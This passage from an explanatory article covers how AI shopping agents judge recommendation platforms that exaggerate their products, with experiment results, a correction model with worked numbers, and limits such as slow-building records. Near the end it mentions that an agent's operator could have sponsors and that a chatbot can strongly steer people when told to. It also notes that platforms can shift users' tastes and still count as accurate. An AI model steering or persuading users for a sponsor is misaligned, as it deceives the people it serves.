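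Two of the six platforms stressed evidence and drawbacks, two gave balanced descriptions, and two exaggerated, praising their products confidently and playing down limitations but not inventing features. The two that exaggerated made up a third of the market but took 73–78% of the top places on the shortlists.

In a second version, a language model compared each purchased product's description with the simulated shopper's review and noted whether the review supported the claims. The agent kept the latest ten notes on each platform. A platform that had disclosed a drawback didn't lose credit when the shopper complained about it. With these records, the exaggerators' share of top places fell to 36–41%, and purchases of the target rose by 5.8 percentage points.

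When platforms competed, shoppers bought the target more than four times as often as when they entered a single platform chosen at random, but much of this gain follows from the design. Most products were on only one or two platforms, and a platform that stocked the target had at least an 80% chance of offering it. Those rules alone would make the target available about 20% of the time with one platform and 87% with six. Real shoppers usually have some idea of where to look, so they should gain less from competition.

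Adding more platforms eventually reduced purchases of the target product. Going from 6 platforms to 24 made it about 8 percentage points more likely that at least one offered the target, but lowered purchases of it by 13 points because more products competed for the three places on the shortlist. When Hong and colleagues extended the shortlist from one product to six, the target appeared on it 38 points more often, but shoppers bought it only 2 points more often.

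The platforms in that experiment couldn't change their style. In the November 2026 model, *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, they choose a promotion intensity s between 0 and 1 and can adjust it as they learn. If an item's true value to the user is r, also between 0 and 1, the platform claims

r + s(1 − r).

An honest platform sets s to 0, while one that sets it to 1 always claims a perfect match. The agent subtracts a correction from each platform's claim and usually picks the highest result. After a purchase, it sees the true value and moves only the chosen platform's correction a fifth of the way towards the latest exaggeration.

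Suppose platform A has an item worth 0.5 and sets s at 0.6, so it claims 0.8, while platform B has an item worth 0.7 and claims 0.7. At first the agent picks A 73% of the time. After two purchases from A, the correction is 0.108, A's score is slightly below B's, and the agent picks A about 48% of the time. If A never changes, that rate eventually falls to 12%. The method works even if every platform always claims a perfect match, because the agent can then tell the platforms apart by their corrections alone.

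*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* tested this on two kinds of market, with 4,096 choices per user. In an artificial market with 16 platforms, users with records ended up 0.048 better off per choice than if they had stayed with their original platform. They were worse off after the first 64 choices, and about a third still were at the end. Users without records were worse off on average at every market size.

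In the second market, based on Amazon's catalogue of musical instruments, the average result was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero. The best item from 16 platforms was only 0.039 better than what the original platform offered, compared with 0.178 in the artificial market, and the agent's imperfect choices reduced the result by 0.046. Users would therefore have lost a little even if every platform had been honest, so exaggeration wasn't the main cause. When the researchers measured value by predicted customer ratings instead of by how closely a product matched the request, the average turned positive. Whether competition helps depends on how much better the alternatives are and on how one measures their value.

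Records build up slowly, which is a practical problem. Suppose 20 platforms all claim a perfect match, but the user's original platform is worth 0.5, one other is worth 1 and the remaining 18 are worth nothing. In the model, the user provably gets at most 0.15 on average over the first ten choices, because the agent has to find out about the bad platforms one purchase at a time.

There is also a formula for how many choices guarantee that a user does at least as well as before. If each platform's exaggeration stays steady, at the settings used in the tests it comes to roughly

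13.4 × number of platforms / average gain from accurate comparison.

With 16 platforms and a gain of 0.1, the formula requires over 2,100 choices to guarantee a benefit, or nearly six years at one a day. This guarantee is conservative. In one test, a benefit appeared after 128 choices when the formula required 1,465. Agents could also learn faster by sharing records, although a platform that suits one user may not suit another.

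Whoever runs the agent could take over the platform's role and have its own sponsors. Neither paper models this. Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot can strongly steer people when its operator tells it to. Users could insist on an agent they pay for themselves or one that outsiders can inspect. If such agents reliably found the platform that suited each user better, pushing would not be worthwhile in the weighted game at any weight below 1.

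That protection covers only items that disappoint. Both papers treat a user's tastes as fixed, so the records compare a claim with how much the user liked the result. Suppose a grocery app persuades a brand 2 drinker to try brand 1, and she comes to prefer it. Because she is satisfied, the app's claim counts as accurate, and the agent will trust the app a little more next time.
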